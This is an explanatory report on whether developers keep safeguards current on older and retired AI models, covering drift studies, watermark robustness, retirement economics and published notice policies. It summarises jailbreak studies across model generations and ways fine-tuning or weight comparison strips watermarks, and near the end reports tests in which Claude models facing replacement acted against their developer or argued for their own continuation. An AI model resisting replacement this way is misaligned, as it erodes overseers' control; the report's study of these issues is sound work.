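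*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique published soon afterwards, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. In its own test of 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March snapshot nearly always answered "prime" and the June one nearly always answered "composite". The critique concluded that neither snapshot could do the task and that only the default guess had changed. More generally, it argued that fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour much more than its capabilities.

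Chen and colleagues then revised the test to use 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. This is compatible with the critics' results because the two tests used different composites. The critics had removed every composite with a factor below 30, but the revised study drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. About two-thirds of those are even or end in 5, so a model can recognise them from the last digit alone. The March snapshot could apparently spot many of these easy cases, but the June snapshot no longer checked for them and usually gave a one-word answer, even when asked to reason step by step.

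The critique is right that the study didn't prove that GPT-4 had lost any ability. But the critique also acknowledges that this is little comfort to a business whose product has stopped working. It adds that OpenAI kept its snapshots for only a few months at the time, so customers could put off the June changes only briefly.

Newer evidence suggests that the problem persists. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through an API alias. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed, a large change that could affect customers who had not edited their code. But the same paper notes that none of the drift studies it reviews, including this experiment, reports the smallest change its method could detect.

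A developer can limit the damage by saving the old version's answers and comparing them one by one with the new version's. It should also run the old version twice, because a model can answer the same question differently by chance. When Chen and colleagues repeated the opinion survey on GPT-3.5, 2.8% of answers changed between runs of the March snapshot and 7.0% between runs of the June snapshot. Between the two snapshots, 27% of answers changed, so chance could explain only a small part of the difference.

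This testing costs roughly the same for a model with a hundred customers as for one with a million. Even a patch that takes two hours to train might need weeks of checks, some of which customers would have to repeat on their own products.

### Downloaded models

Whoever runs a copy of an open-weight model decides whether to install a fix, and the people most likely to misuse the old version have the least reason to install it.

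Many users run edited versions of the model. They compress the original to fit a smaller computer, fine-tune it for a particular job or merge it with another model, and then share the result. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) reports almost 200,000 edited models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, with more than 200 million downloads. A patch trained for the original might work poorly on these models because their weights are different. It would need to be tested on each one, and many have no one maintaining them.

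A developer can achieve little by withdrawing a model that people have already downloaded. In August 2024, for example, the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, from the Hugging Face page where most people had obtained it. Programs that downloaded the model from that page stopped working, but other users already had copies and soon put them online.

Google faced a similar limit with its Gemma models. In autumn 2025 it removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try Google's models, after US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented a sexual misconduct allegation against her. Google said it had never meant Gemma to be a consumer tool for answering factual questions. Removing it was a sensible response to the complaint because it made it harder for casual users to treat Gemma as a chatbot. But developers could still use the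 model through the API, and the downloaded weights would produce the same false claims as before.

Releasing the weights of an old hosted model, unlike retiring it, lets researchers study the model and users keep it for as long as they like. Elon Musk's company xAI published the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024 and those of Grok 2 in August 2025, after newer models had replaced Grok 2 in its chatbot. Once the weights are public, xAI can no longer add a classifier or a system prompt for everyone who uses the model. A developer should therefore apply any safety training it considers essential before the release, though users can weaken that training later.

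Publishing a fix is still worthwhile, because many companies that run open models want them to be safe and would install an update that was small, well tested and easy to reverse. A file of a few megabytes is easier to distribute than a new set of weights. A cloud company could also apply the fix for all its customers at once, as long as it checked for regressions first.

### Watermarks built into the weights

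Anyone who downloads a model can switch off a watermark that is added during sampling. So researchers have tried to build the watermark into the weights, so that the model produces watermarked text with any ordinary sampling software.

One method is distillation, in which a model learns to imitate another. The developer generates text with a green-list watermark and trains the model on it until the model favours green tokens by itself. The existing detector still works on the model's output. Another method, GaussMark, adds a little secret random noise to some of the weights. The detector checks whether a text fits that noise better than chance would predict, which requires running the model on the text.

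Gloaguen and colleagues tested how well these watermarks survive the changes users commonly make. They watermarked Llama-2-7B, altered it and generated 100 passages of 200 tokens after each change. They set the detector to flag 5% of unmarked text, so a detection rate near 5% means the watermark is gone.

| Change to the watermarked model | Distilled green-list watermark detected | GaussMark detected |
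|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Compression to 4 bits per weight (NF4) | 98% | 97% |
| Removal of half the weights (WANDA) | 100% | 97% |
| Equal merge with the original model | 50% | 68% |
| Fine-tuning on maths, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% |
| Fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% |
| Fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% |

Compression and pruning are designed to preserve the model's behaviour, so they preserve the watermark too. Fine-tuning on ordinary web text, however, trains the model to write without the watermark. Someone adapting the model for a newspaper might remove most of it by accident. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) had already found the same weakness in distilled watermarks. The paper suggested using such watermarks on chat models that people are unlikely to fine-tune further.

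More training on watermarked text helps the watermark survive later fine-tuning, but not well enough. Gloaguen and colleagues distilled a watermark into a small GPT-2 model using about 9 billion tokens instead of 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, the detector caught 84% of passages, compared with 73% for the model trained on less text. Repeating this on a large model would be expensive and might not bring the same benefit.

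Distillation can also damage a fine-tuned model. *WAPITI* (2024) found that distilling a watermark into such a model significantly impaired the abilities it had gained from fine-tuning. This is a serious drawback for older models, because people often keep using them for those abilities.

Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, put the watermark in the last layer of the model, which turns its internal calculations into a score for each token. They add a small correction to this layer that raises the scores of certain tokens. Which tokens it favours depends on the meaning of the preceding text, so the pattern can survive some rewording. The detector calculates:

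LLR = (1/T) × Σ log(p_marked / p_original)

T is the number of tokens, and the two probabilities are the ones the watermarked and original models assign to each token. A positive score means the text fits the watermarked model better. With the threshold set to flag 1% of unmarked text, the detector still caught 91% of passages from Llama-2-7B and 79% from Mistral-7B after another language model had paraphrased them.

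OpenStamp held up better than its rivals when the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on web text, though it weakened as training went on. After they fine-tuned the model to follow instructions, the detector caught all the news-style passages but only about 70% of answers to instructions, which are what most people would use such a model to produce. The detector also has no fixed false-positive rate, because the typical score of unmarked text varies with its source, so OpenStamp is a poor basis for accusing a student of cheating.

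The main obstacle for older open models is that the original weights must stay secret. Anyone who has both versions can subtract the original's last layer from the watermarked one's and recover the correction. Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't work for models whose original weights are already public. Other weight-based watermarks have a simpler version of this problem, since a user who wants unmarked text can keep using the original. A developer that is about to release an old hosted model, as xAI did with Grok 2, can still add the watermark before the first download, because nobody outside the company has the original weights yet.

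## Whether developers maintain older models, and why many stop

Developers maintain safeguards on some older models. OpenAI built a router for conversations with GPT-4o, and in February 2026 Anthropic was running its weapons classifiers on two models it called legacy. It is harder to tell how often developers do this, because they publish detailed safety reports on new models and very little about the models they replace.

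### What developers disclose

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored nine developers on what they disclose about changes made after release. Six documented substantial new safety tests for major releases. Eight kept a public changelog, but only two used it to flag changes that affect safety, such as a stricter filter. Outsiders could not confirm for any of the nine that the system now in use has the same weights, system prompt and classifiers as the one described in the published safety report.

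These figures measure disclosure and are only weak evidence about maintenance. An outsider might be unable to tell whether a developer had given an old model a better classifier or quietly removed one. Abraham and Bucknall caution that a low score is not evidence of misconduct. Other researchers could learn more by testing old models, but six of the nine developers have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or contain clauses about competing products that could discourage it.

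### OpenAI's safety evaluations hub

A system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, describes the model as it was at launch. In May 2025, OpenAI launched a web page that could have filled this gap, the *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), which was meant to share results "on an ongoing basis". It covered disallowed content, jailbreaks, factual errors, and whether a model follows the developer's instructions when a user's message conflicts with them. OpenAI promised periodic updates, and Engadget, in *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*, told readers to expect them regularly.

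An unofficial copy of the hub saved in February 2026 still gave 14 May 2025 as the date of the last update, though the copy may have lagged behind the live page. Five months after the hub launched, OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) still listed it among the company's transparency measures. Readers can use the hub to compare OpenAI models, but results from May 2025 can't show whether any of those models gained or lost protection afterward.

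By 2026 OpenAI was directing readers of its main safety page to a newer site, *Deployment safety*, where it promises information on how deployed models perform in evaluations. On 24 November 2026, the updates on the site's front page were about new or current products, such as GPT-6 Cyber, ChatGPT Images 2.6 and the October versions of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. None was about GPT-4o, although OpenAI was still selling two snapshots of it through the API.

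OpenAI's reports include older models as baselines for newer ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* says the scores for earlier models come from their latest versions, so OpenAI does retest some of them. But each release brings a newer baseline. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update* compares the new model with the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant, and warns that scores from earlier reports are generally not comparable because the policies, graders and datasets have changed. OpenAI also drops tests that have become too easy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* said the company would soon stop publishing one test set on which its recent models were nearly perfect. So once a model is no longer a baseline, outsiders can't work out how it would do on the current tests.

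OpenAI followed the same pattern when it responded to outside criticism in August 2025. Anthropic had tested several of OpenAI's released models and found weaknesses, including too much cooperation with people trying to misuse them. OpenAI replied that GPT-5 had improved significantly in this area and was also less sycophantic. Those improvements would benefit people who moved to GPT-5, but the reply didn't establish whether the models Anthropic had tested had become any safer.

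OpenAI reports safety improvements mainly in new models and in its current default. It is unknown whether OpenAI also improves its other models. It may do nothing to them, or it may not publicise what it does. The documents therefore don't establish that developers abandon older models.

### Safety across model generations

A developer could protect people simply by moving them to the newest model if each new model were safer than the last. *JailMeter* (2026) offers some evidence that newer models are safer. It reports tests of 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models, in which the newer models generally resisted better, especially within the same family. Smaller models sometimes resisted better than larger ones because they couldn't follow a complicated jailbreak well enough to produce anything harmful, and a weak older model may be safe for the same reason.

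Other comparisons suggest that newer models are not always safer. *PandaGuard* (2025) found no consistent improvement in safety over time and gives the example of Qwen3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which could be less safe than Qwen2.5. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* mentions a Gemini model that did worse on safety tests than its predecessors.

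Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, used an automated search to find attacks on four generations of Google's Gemma. Gemma 3 was the most vulnerable and Gemma 4 the least, so moving from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 would have meant losing some protection. The results also varied by subject. Cybercrime was the category the attacks exploited most in the first three generations, at 47% to 83%, but it fell to 2% in Gemma 4. Misinformation rose from 17% in Gemma 2 to 80% in Gemma 3 and was still 53% in Gemma 4. Mitra ran the search only three times per model and does not claim that the differences are statistically significant.

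One of Mitra's results does support replacement. Attacks that had succeeded on one model generation worked only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time when he replayed them on others. Moving users to a different model would defeat most attacks tailored to the old one, at least until attackers searched for new ones.

Security flaws in the code that models write can last longer. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) describes an earlier study of four versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama. Some kinds of flaw persisted from version to version, and others returned after an improvement. A customer who upgrades to escape a particular flaw should therefore check the new model for it.

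All of these studies compare different models. To find out whether developers maintain a model that is still on sale, a researcher would have to report a flaw, wait a few months and repeat the same attack on the same snapshot through the same service. None of the studies did this. The experiment would be cheap, and customers would learn more about maintenance from it than from another comparison of model generations.

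### Why an old model is expensive to keep

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) says the company retires models because the cost and complexity of keeping them publicly available "scales roughly linearly with the number of models we serve". Keeping twenty models available would therefore cost about twice as much as keeping ten.

This happens because each model needs accelerators (the specialised chips that run AI models) with its own weights loaded into their memory. An accelerator holding one model can't immediately process a request for another. A model that gets few requests therefore leaves its accelerators idle most of the time, and their cost is spread over fewer requests than it would be for a busy model.

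As an illustration, suppose a developer keeps 48 accelerators ready for an old model at $3 an hour each. The prices and quantities here are invented, but the arithmetic shows how the cost depends on traffic:

48 × $3 × 24 hours × 365 days ≈ $1.26 million a year

| Requests a day | Cost of the accelerators per request |
|---|---|
| 1 million | $0.0035 |
| 10,000 | $0.35 |

At 10,000 requests a day, a request arrives about every nine seconds and costs a hundred times as much as it would on the busy model. Cutting the number of accelerators to eight would lower the cost to about 6 cents a request, but would leave less spare capacity for a sudden rise in demand or a breakdown. The developer could also load the model only when somebody asks for it, but the user would then have to wait. If accelerators are scarce, the true cost may exceed the hourly price, because the developer could have used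 them for a newer model with customers waiting. OpenAI's *Model release notes* gave a similar reason in May 2026 for retiring o3 and GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT, saying that OpenAI wanted to "better serve our newer, most capable models".

Developers can keep a model available for years despite these costs. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and scheduled its removal from the API for October 2026. Anthropic is considering keeping some retired models available to the public if it can make this cheaper and simpler.

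### Engineers, tests and reluctant customers

An old model also takes up engineers' time even if nobody changes it. The software that serves it depends on other software, which needs security fixes, and on chips that eventually wear out. When the developer installs a new generation of chips, an engineer has to make sure the old model still runs on them at a reasonable speed. Safeguards add to this work. For example, a probe trained on the model's activations needs checking whenever the serving software changes. The engineers who know how to do this work are usually also building the next model.

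Regression testing a safety update also costs the developer about as much for a few customers as for many. Those few may not want the update, since many of them chose a fixed snapshot to avoid changes. A new classifier that blocks one legitimate request in a thousand could bother them more than a danger they have never encountered. This is a reasonable argument for leaving an old model alone, but it is weaker for safeguards that hardly affect ordinary answers, such as reviewing saved conversations for signs of misuse.

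### How few users is few

When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT in January 2026, it reported "only 0.1% of users still choosing GPT-4o each day" and said that retiring models let it focus on the ones most people use. That 0.1% could be hundreds of thousands of people, according to *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in To Vima.

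OpenAI had also reduced GPT-4o's share of users by letting only paying users choose it. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose the model. Some of the remaining users relied on it for emotional support, so each conversation may have carried more risk than an average one. A small share of users suggests a small total harm only if those users face roughly the same risk as everyone else.

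According to the Journal's sources, OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they were retiring GPT-4o partly because they found its potential for harm difficult to contain and preferred to push users to safer alternatives. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* contrasts this with the official explanation of declining use. Keegan's *OpenAI shuttering 4o model due to sycophancy that was hard to control* gives the same account, but both articles rely on the Journal, so they don't confirm it independently. The two explanations are compatible, since a developer will find it easier to give up on repairing a model when few people use it.

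### Moving customers to newer models

Developers also have a commercial reason to retire models, because most customers who lose one buy another from the same company. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied how public code on GitHub changed when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withdrew models. He matched 5,139 code changes to official retirements and had two people check a sample of 300. Only 8% of the changes that named a new model moved to a different provider. Another 16% kept the first provider and added a second. Customers whose software had broken were no more likely to leave than the others.

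Kim calls retirement "a forced upgrade funnel". His evidence shows that retirement keeps customers, but it doesn't show that developers retire models for that reason. The evidence also comes from public projects, many of them small. A bank with private code and a large contract might bargain harder or be quicker to leave.

### When a retrofit pays

A developer deciding whether to add a safeguard to an older model can compare the harm it would prevent with the cost of making it. The retrofit is worthwhile if:

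h × N > C

Here h is the average harm avoided per request, in dollars, N is the number of requests left before retirement, and C is the cost of building and testing the safeguard. If the safeguard costs money to run, the developer should subtract the running cost per request from h.

Suppose a classifier would cost $300,000 to build and test, and would prevent one harmful answer in every million requests. If that answer would have done $2,000 of damage, h is $0.002. These figures are again invented:

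| Requests a day | Days until retirement | Harm avoided | Worth $300,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 365 | $730,000 | Yes |
| 1 million | 90 | $180,000 | No |
| 10,000 | 365 | $7,300 | No |

The classifier must run on the busy model for 150 days to repay its cost. If the model has 180 days left and the classifier takes 60 days to build, it will run for only 120 days, providing protection worth $240,000, which is less than it cost. Delay therefore weakens the financial case for adding safeguards. Announcing a retirement date has the same effect, because it limits the time left and encourages some customers to leave early. A developer that plans to retire a model can therefore neglect its safeguards, then retire it because they are out of date.

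The inequality also shows why some retrofits are much easier to justify. If the developer has already built a text classifier for its newest model, it may need to spend only $20,000 to test it with the older one. With the busy model, the developer would recover that cost in ten days.

Rare disasters can matter more than everyday harms. A one-in-a-trillion chance per request of a catastrophe costing $10 billion adds a cent to h, five times the figure in the example. This may help explain why Anthropic keeps weapons classifiers on its more capable older models. But nobody can measure such a probability accurately, so two careful developers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

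### Harm that the developer doesn't pay for

The calculation so far includes everyone's losses, but a developer's own accounts include only the losses that reach it through lawsuits, refunds, fines or lost sales. If it bears a share s of the harm, its own test is:

s × h × N > C

In the first row of the table, a $300,000 retrofit prevents $730,000 of harm. If the developer would have borne 20% of that harm, the retrofit saves it only $146,000, so the developer loses money even though society benefits overall. The developer would break even only if it bore at least 41% of the harm.

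Much of the harm from an AI model falls on people who never bought anything from its developer. The victim of a scam email doesn't know which model wrote it and can't put pressure on the developer by canceling a subscription. This problem is worse with older models, because the remaining customers want the model unchanged and the people it might hurt have no say.

Lawsuits can shift more of the cost of harm onto the developer. The families suing over GPT-4o are trying to make OpenAI pay for losses they would otherwise bear themselves. But liability encourages developers to retire models as well as repair them. A company that fears a large judgment may prefer withdrawing a model to explaining in court why its classifier missed something. Lawsuits are also slow, and the GPT-4o cases remain undecided.

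Business customers give developers another reason to maintain old models, because they may pay for stability and ask for evidence of safety before signing. Kim's results suggest this pressure is weak once a customer has built a product on a model, since so few leave. Users who complain publicly can have more effect, as they did with GPT-4o, but those users were demanding access to the model, not better safeguards.

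A reputation for maintaining older models is valuable only if people can tell which developers deserve it, and Abraham and Bucknall's results suggest that people mostly can't. Regulation can avoid this problem by requiring maintenance whether or not customers notice it, as the EU's marking rules do for systems already on the market.

### Retirement as a safety measure

The argument for retiring an old model instead of repairing it is that retirement removes every fault, including those nobody has found, while a classifier or router can miss some. Retirement also frees engineers to improve the models that most people use, which could prevent more harm than repairing a model with few users. If the Journal's account of GPT-4o is right, OpenAI tried repairing that model first and found that this wasn't enough.

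But retirement protects nobody until it happens. Imagine an old model that gives five harmful answers a day and has 180 days left:

| Choice | Harmful answers over 180 days |
|---|---|
| Leave it unchanged until retirement | 900 |
| Add a classifier after 14 days that stops 80% of them | 236 |
| Retire it today, with a successor that gives 60% fewer | 360 |
| Retire it today, with a successor that gives 90% fewer | 90 |

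Immediate retirement is the best choice only if the successor is much safer, and Mitra and *PandaGuard* found that developers can't assume it will be. Retiring the model in 180 days without a retrofit is by far the worst choice. A developer that says it will protect people by retiring a model should therefore also explain how it will protect them until then.

Immediate retirement also does a lot of damage to customers. Kim estimated that developers made 82% of their migrations away from retired models after the shutdown date, with a median delay of 39 days. Of the genuine migrations after shutdown, 40% were repairs to a broken product, and most of the rest mentioned no breakage or only tidied up a list of models. Some failures were hard to notice. One app for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time because its code hid the error.

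Fewer changes came late when customers had longer notice. After Anthropic's notices of 60 to 114 days, 89% of changes came late, compared with 13% after OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API. The comparison is imperfect because the Assistants API was a service that customers had to replace with new code, so they may have planned earlier. But longer notice also prolongs exposure to harmful answers. The model in the example would give 300 during 60 days of notice and 1,825 during a year. A developer that gives long notice therefore has more reason to retrofit the model.

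Moving to a new model doesn't guarantee a safe product either. Only 4.5% of the code changes in Kim's study mentioned a set of tests for the new model's behaviour. A developer that retires a model instead of repairing it avoids some testing, but its customers then have to run their own tests, and most apparently don't.

### Where a retired model remains available

A model can also remain available to some customers after its developer retires it. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's cloud service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Command R, from the Canadian company Cohere, lasted 338 days longer on Amazon's service than on Cohere's own. OpenAI kept GPT-4o in its API after removing it from ChatGPT.

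Safeguards can also differ between services. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's cloud applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not.

Some users try to build their own replacement for a model that is being retired. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported on people doing this days before the model left ChatGPT. A homemade version has only the safeguards its maker adds, and someone who resented OpenAI's router is unlikely to add a similar one.

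A developer can't remove an open-weight model from use by retiring it, and the people running one often neglect even simple repairs. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) tracked publicly reachable servers running Ollama, a popular program for hosting open-weight models. Of the internet addresses running a version with a known security flaw, only 0.43% to 2.90% were upgraded to a fixed version during the study. Between 30% and 65% disappeared, and hundreds of new addresses appeared running versions already out of date. These flaws were in the hosting software, where they are easier to fix than in a model. A company that hosts its own model can apply a retrofit for all users at once, so it has much less excuse for leaving an old model unprotected.

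### What retirement costs other people

When a model becomes unavailable, researchers can no longer check earlier work that used it. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) examined 8,931 mentions of AI models in biomedical papers. In 41.6% of them, the model had a confirmed retirement date within two years of the paper's publication. About a third of the 172 papers citing Claude Sonnet 3.5 appeared after Anthropic had retired it. If one of those papers reported that the model gave dangerous medical advice, another team could no longer repeat the test through the API. Keeping a model available to approved researchers would avoid much of this loss without exposing the public to the model.

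Anthropic has identified a more unusual drawback, which is that retiring a model can itself create a safety risk. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models acted against their developer's intentions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred to argue for its continued existence by ethical means, but it behaved in more worrying ways when the test ruled those out. These situations were artificial, and Anthropic thinks it can train models to respond better, so the risk calls for careful retirement but is a poor reason to keep an unsafe model running.

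## Published retirement and preservation policies

Developers publish retirement policies so that customers have time to change their software before they lose access to a model. OpenAI and Anthropic both define the stages of a model's life, set a minimum notice period and recommend replacements. Neither company promises to keep a model's safeguards current while people are still using it.

TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), a guide for system administrators, summarises how Google retires models in its Gemini API. The Microsoft terms in the table may have changed, because they come mainly from an undated copy of Microsoft's page on Azure OpenAI, its service for selling OpenAI's models.

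| Company | Status labels | Minimum notice | Exception for safety | Access after retirement | Promise to keep safeguards current |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (API) | Active, deprecated, shutdown | Six months for generally available models; three for specialised variants and image models; as little as two weeks for previews | Yes, for safety or compliance | Dedicated capacity "in some cases" | None |
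| Anthropic (API) | Active, legacy, deprecated, retired | 60 days for publicly released models | None stated | Requests fail; Opus 3 is an exception | None |
| Google (Gemini API) | Not established | Not established; listed dates are the earliest possible | Not established | Requests to some models go to a newer one | Not established |
| Microsoft (Azure OpenAI) | Available, deprecated, retired | Not established; at least 12 months' availability, then six more for existing customers | Not established | Requests fail | Not established |

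Operating system makers usually publish how long they will supply security fixes. OpenAI and Anthropic publish only the date a model will stop working. They may still improve an older model's safeguards, as Anthropic did when it kept changing its weapons classifiers, but they have published no commitment to keep doing so that customers can rely on.

### OpenAI's minimums and the GPT-4o notice

The three-month notice period applies to versions of a model that OpenAI has adapted for a specific use, such as chat, coding or long research tasks. OpenAI can shorten any of its notice periods if "safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline".

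OpenAI changed these terms during 2026. In June, it still promised "as much notice as reasonably possible" when a safety problem forced an early retirement. By November, it had removed that sentence and added a three-month notice class for image models. OpenAI gave six months' notice for three image models on 2 June, but three months' notice for gpt-image-2 on 10 November. A customer therefore can't assume that the notice period in force when it adopts a model will still apply when the model is withdrawn.

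The notice for GPT-4o is harder to reconcile with the policy. OpenAI's page lists a notice date of 14 October 2026 and a shutdown date of 14 January 2027 for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. That is 92 days' notice, about half the minimum for a generally available model. None of the four is a preview or resembles OpenAI's examples of specialised variants. OpenAI had given customers 184 days to move off the original May 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o.

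OpenAI's entry gives no reason for the shorter period, as Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) pointed out that month. OpenAI's *Changelog* has no entry for the October notice, although OpenAI had used the changelog in August to announce the withdrawal of several transcription models. A user on OpenAI's developer forum complained that the shutdown came "without required notice", and the thread had no replies by mid-November. The shutdown date still stood on 26 November, when Digital Matters checked it for *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026).

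The exception for safety or compliance would allow three months' notice, but OpenAI has not said that it used the exception, so it is unclear whether OpenAI followed its policy.

The shutdown also removes safeguards that customers have built, because fine-tuned versions of the four models stop working on the same day as the originals. A company that had fine-tuned GPT-4o mini to refuse certain requests will lose that training. OpenAI will accept no new self-serve fine-tuning jobs from 15 December, so the company would have to use a system prompt or a classifier to get the same behaviour from the replacement, or move to a model it can still train.

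### Different terms for ChatGPT

OpenAI's minimum notice periods apply to its API, and ChatGPT users have had much less warning. When GPT-5 replaced older models in August 2025, Willison (2025) observed that there was "no deprecation period at all" for them. Altman later promised ample notice for GPT-4o, but OpenAI announced the model's withdrawal on 29 January 2026, only 15 days before it took effect.

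OpenAI's assurances to business customers seemed firmer, but they covered only its plans at the time. According to VentureBeat's *ChatGPT users dismayed as OpenAI pulls popular models GPT-4o, o3 and more*, a spokesperson said at the GPT-5 launch that OpenAI did "not currently plan to deprecate older models" in the API. Less than two months later, on 26 September, OpenAI announced the withdrawal of several GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 snapshots, giving developers at least six months' notice.

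In November 2026 OpenAI said it will usually retire ChatGPT models that are "two generations back" to free computing power for newer ones, as TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* reported. GPT-5.6 will leave the app's main chat on 23 December, less than six months after it reached the API on 9 July.

TechRadar also reported that the successor, GPT-6.2 Sol, protects teenagers better in conversations about emotional reliance, disordered eating and dangerous activities. OpenAI described this as an improvement in the new model, and people who keep using GPT-5.6 until it is retired may not benefit from it.

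OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* explains that an organisation's administrators can switch on selected older models for a limited transition period. This helps a university finish a project with the model it started with, but it leaves the decision about an older model's risks to an administrator who may know little about them.

### How long Claude models last

Anthropic guarantees a shorter notice period than OpenAI, but it also gives a tentative earliest retirement date for each active model, so customers can plan further ahead. For Claude Opus 4.8, which answers requests diverted from Fable 5, that date is 28 May 2027. Claude Haiku 4.5 is still active, although its date passed on 15 October 2026. Claude Mythos Preview has been deprecated since 9 June 2026 but still has no retirement date, although Anthropic defines deprecated models as having one.

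The table below lists each model's service life, measured from the snapshot date in its model ID to Anthropic's retirement date. The figures are approximate because a snapshot can be a few weeks older than the public release.

| Model | Snapshot date | Retirement date | Service life | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3 | 29 February 2024 | 21 July 2025 | 17 months | 181 days |
| Claude Opus 3 | 29 February 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 22 months | 189 days |
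| Claude Haiku 3 | 7 March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 25 months | 60 days |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 22 October 2024 | 19 February 2026 | 16 months | 62 days |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19 February 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 12 months | 114 days |
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 months | 62 days |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months | 61 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months | 61 days |
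| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 November 2025 | 22 January 2027 | 15 months | 60 days |

The three Claude 3 models lasted between 17 and 25 months. From Sonnet 3.7 onward, no model in the table lasts longer than 15 months. Notice periods have also become shorter, and Anthropic now gives almost exactly the minimum. For Opus 4.1, the notice period took up two of its 12 months.

Some OpenAI models have lasted much longer. The June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 remained in the API for about 40 months, and the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o will have lasted 29 months when it is retired. OpenAI plans to retire GPT-5 after 16 months, so its newer models may not last as long.

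Retiring models sooner has mixed effects on safety. People spend less time using a model with outdated protections, but the developer also has less time to recover the cost of a retrofit. If a classifier takes two months to build and the developer starts work on the day it announces the retirement, it will retire the model before the classifier is ready.

Anthropic's policy has no exception for safety, but customers can still lose access to a model without the usual notice. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days in June 2026 after a government order, and its customers did not get the 60 days' notice they would have had before a retirement.

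### One model with several retirement dates

A cloud company that sells another developer's model may set its own retirement date for it. Anthropic's dates apply to its own API and to the cloud services that Anthropic operates. Amazon sets the dates for Bedrock, and Google sets them for the version of Claude it manages on Google Cloud. Claude 3 Haiku stayed on Amazon's service for months after Anthropic had withdrawn it. Anthropic emails affected customers of its own API but tells cloud customers to check which dates apply to them.

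Microsoft planned to retire the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o before OpenAI, on a date that depended on how the customer had bought capacity. According to a February 2026 reply on the Microsoft Learn forum, standard deployments would end on 31 March 2026 and three other kinds on 1 October. OpenAI planned to keep serving the snapshot until January 2027.

Companies that build products on a model can drop it on a different date from its developer. GitHub's *GPT-4.1 deprecated* (2026) announced that GitHub had removed the model from Copilot, its coding assistant, on 1 June. That was more than seven months before the model's planned shutdown in OpenAI's API. A business that used GPT-4.1 both in Copilot and in its own software would have needed to plan two migrations.

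Cloud companies and developers also differ in how they handle requests to retired models. When a customer calls a retired Claude model, Anthropic's API returns an error. Google began sending requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to newer models on 1 December 2026, according to TecAdmin. This keeps the customer's software working, but its answers, speed and costs can change.

Google's approach is probably safer for an app that nobody maintains, provided that the newer model has better protections. It moves every user on the first day, whereas Kim found that most developers changed their code only after a model had stopped working. But an error is hard to miss, while a redirected request can send a sensitive task to an untested model without the customer noticing. Customers may first notice the change on their bill, because one of the two replacements, Gemini 3.8 Flash, will double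 in price on 1 January 2027, a month after the redirection began.

### Anthropic's promise to keep the weights

A developer can retire a model without deleting it. On 4 November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models, and of any models it uses extensively inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Stored weights don't occupy the accelerators needed to serve a model, and Anthropic called the commitment a "small and low-cost first step".

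Anthropic gave four reasons for reducing the harm that retiring models does. Some Claude models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement, some users depend on a particular model, and researchers can no longer study retired models. The fourth reason, which Anthropic called the most speculative, was model welfare, the possibility that an AI system has experiences or preferences that matter morally, so that retiring it could wrong it.

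Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retiring it. Staff ask the model about its development and use, and record any preferences it expresses about how the company should build and deploy future models. Anthropic keeps the transcripts along with the model's weights and the company's own analysis of the deployment. It did not commit to acting on the preferences.

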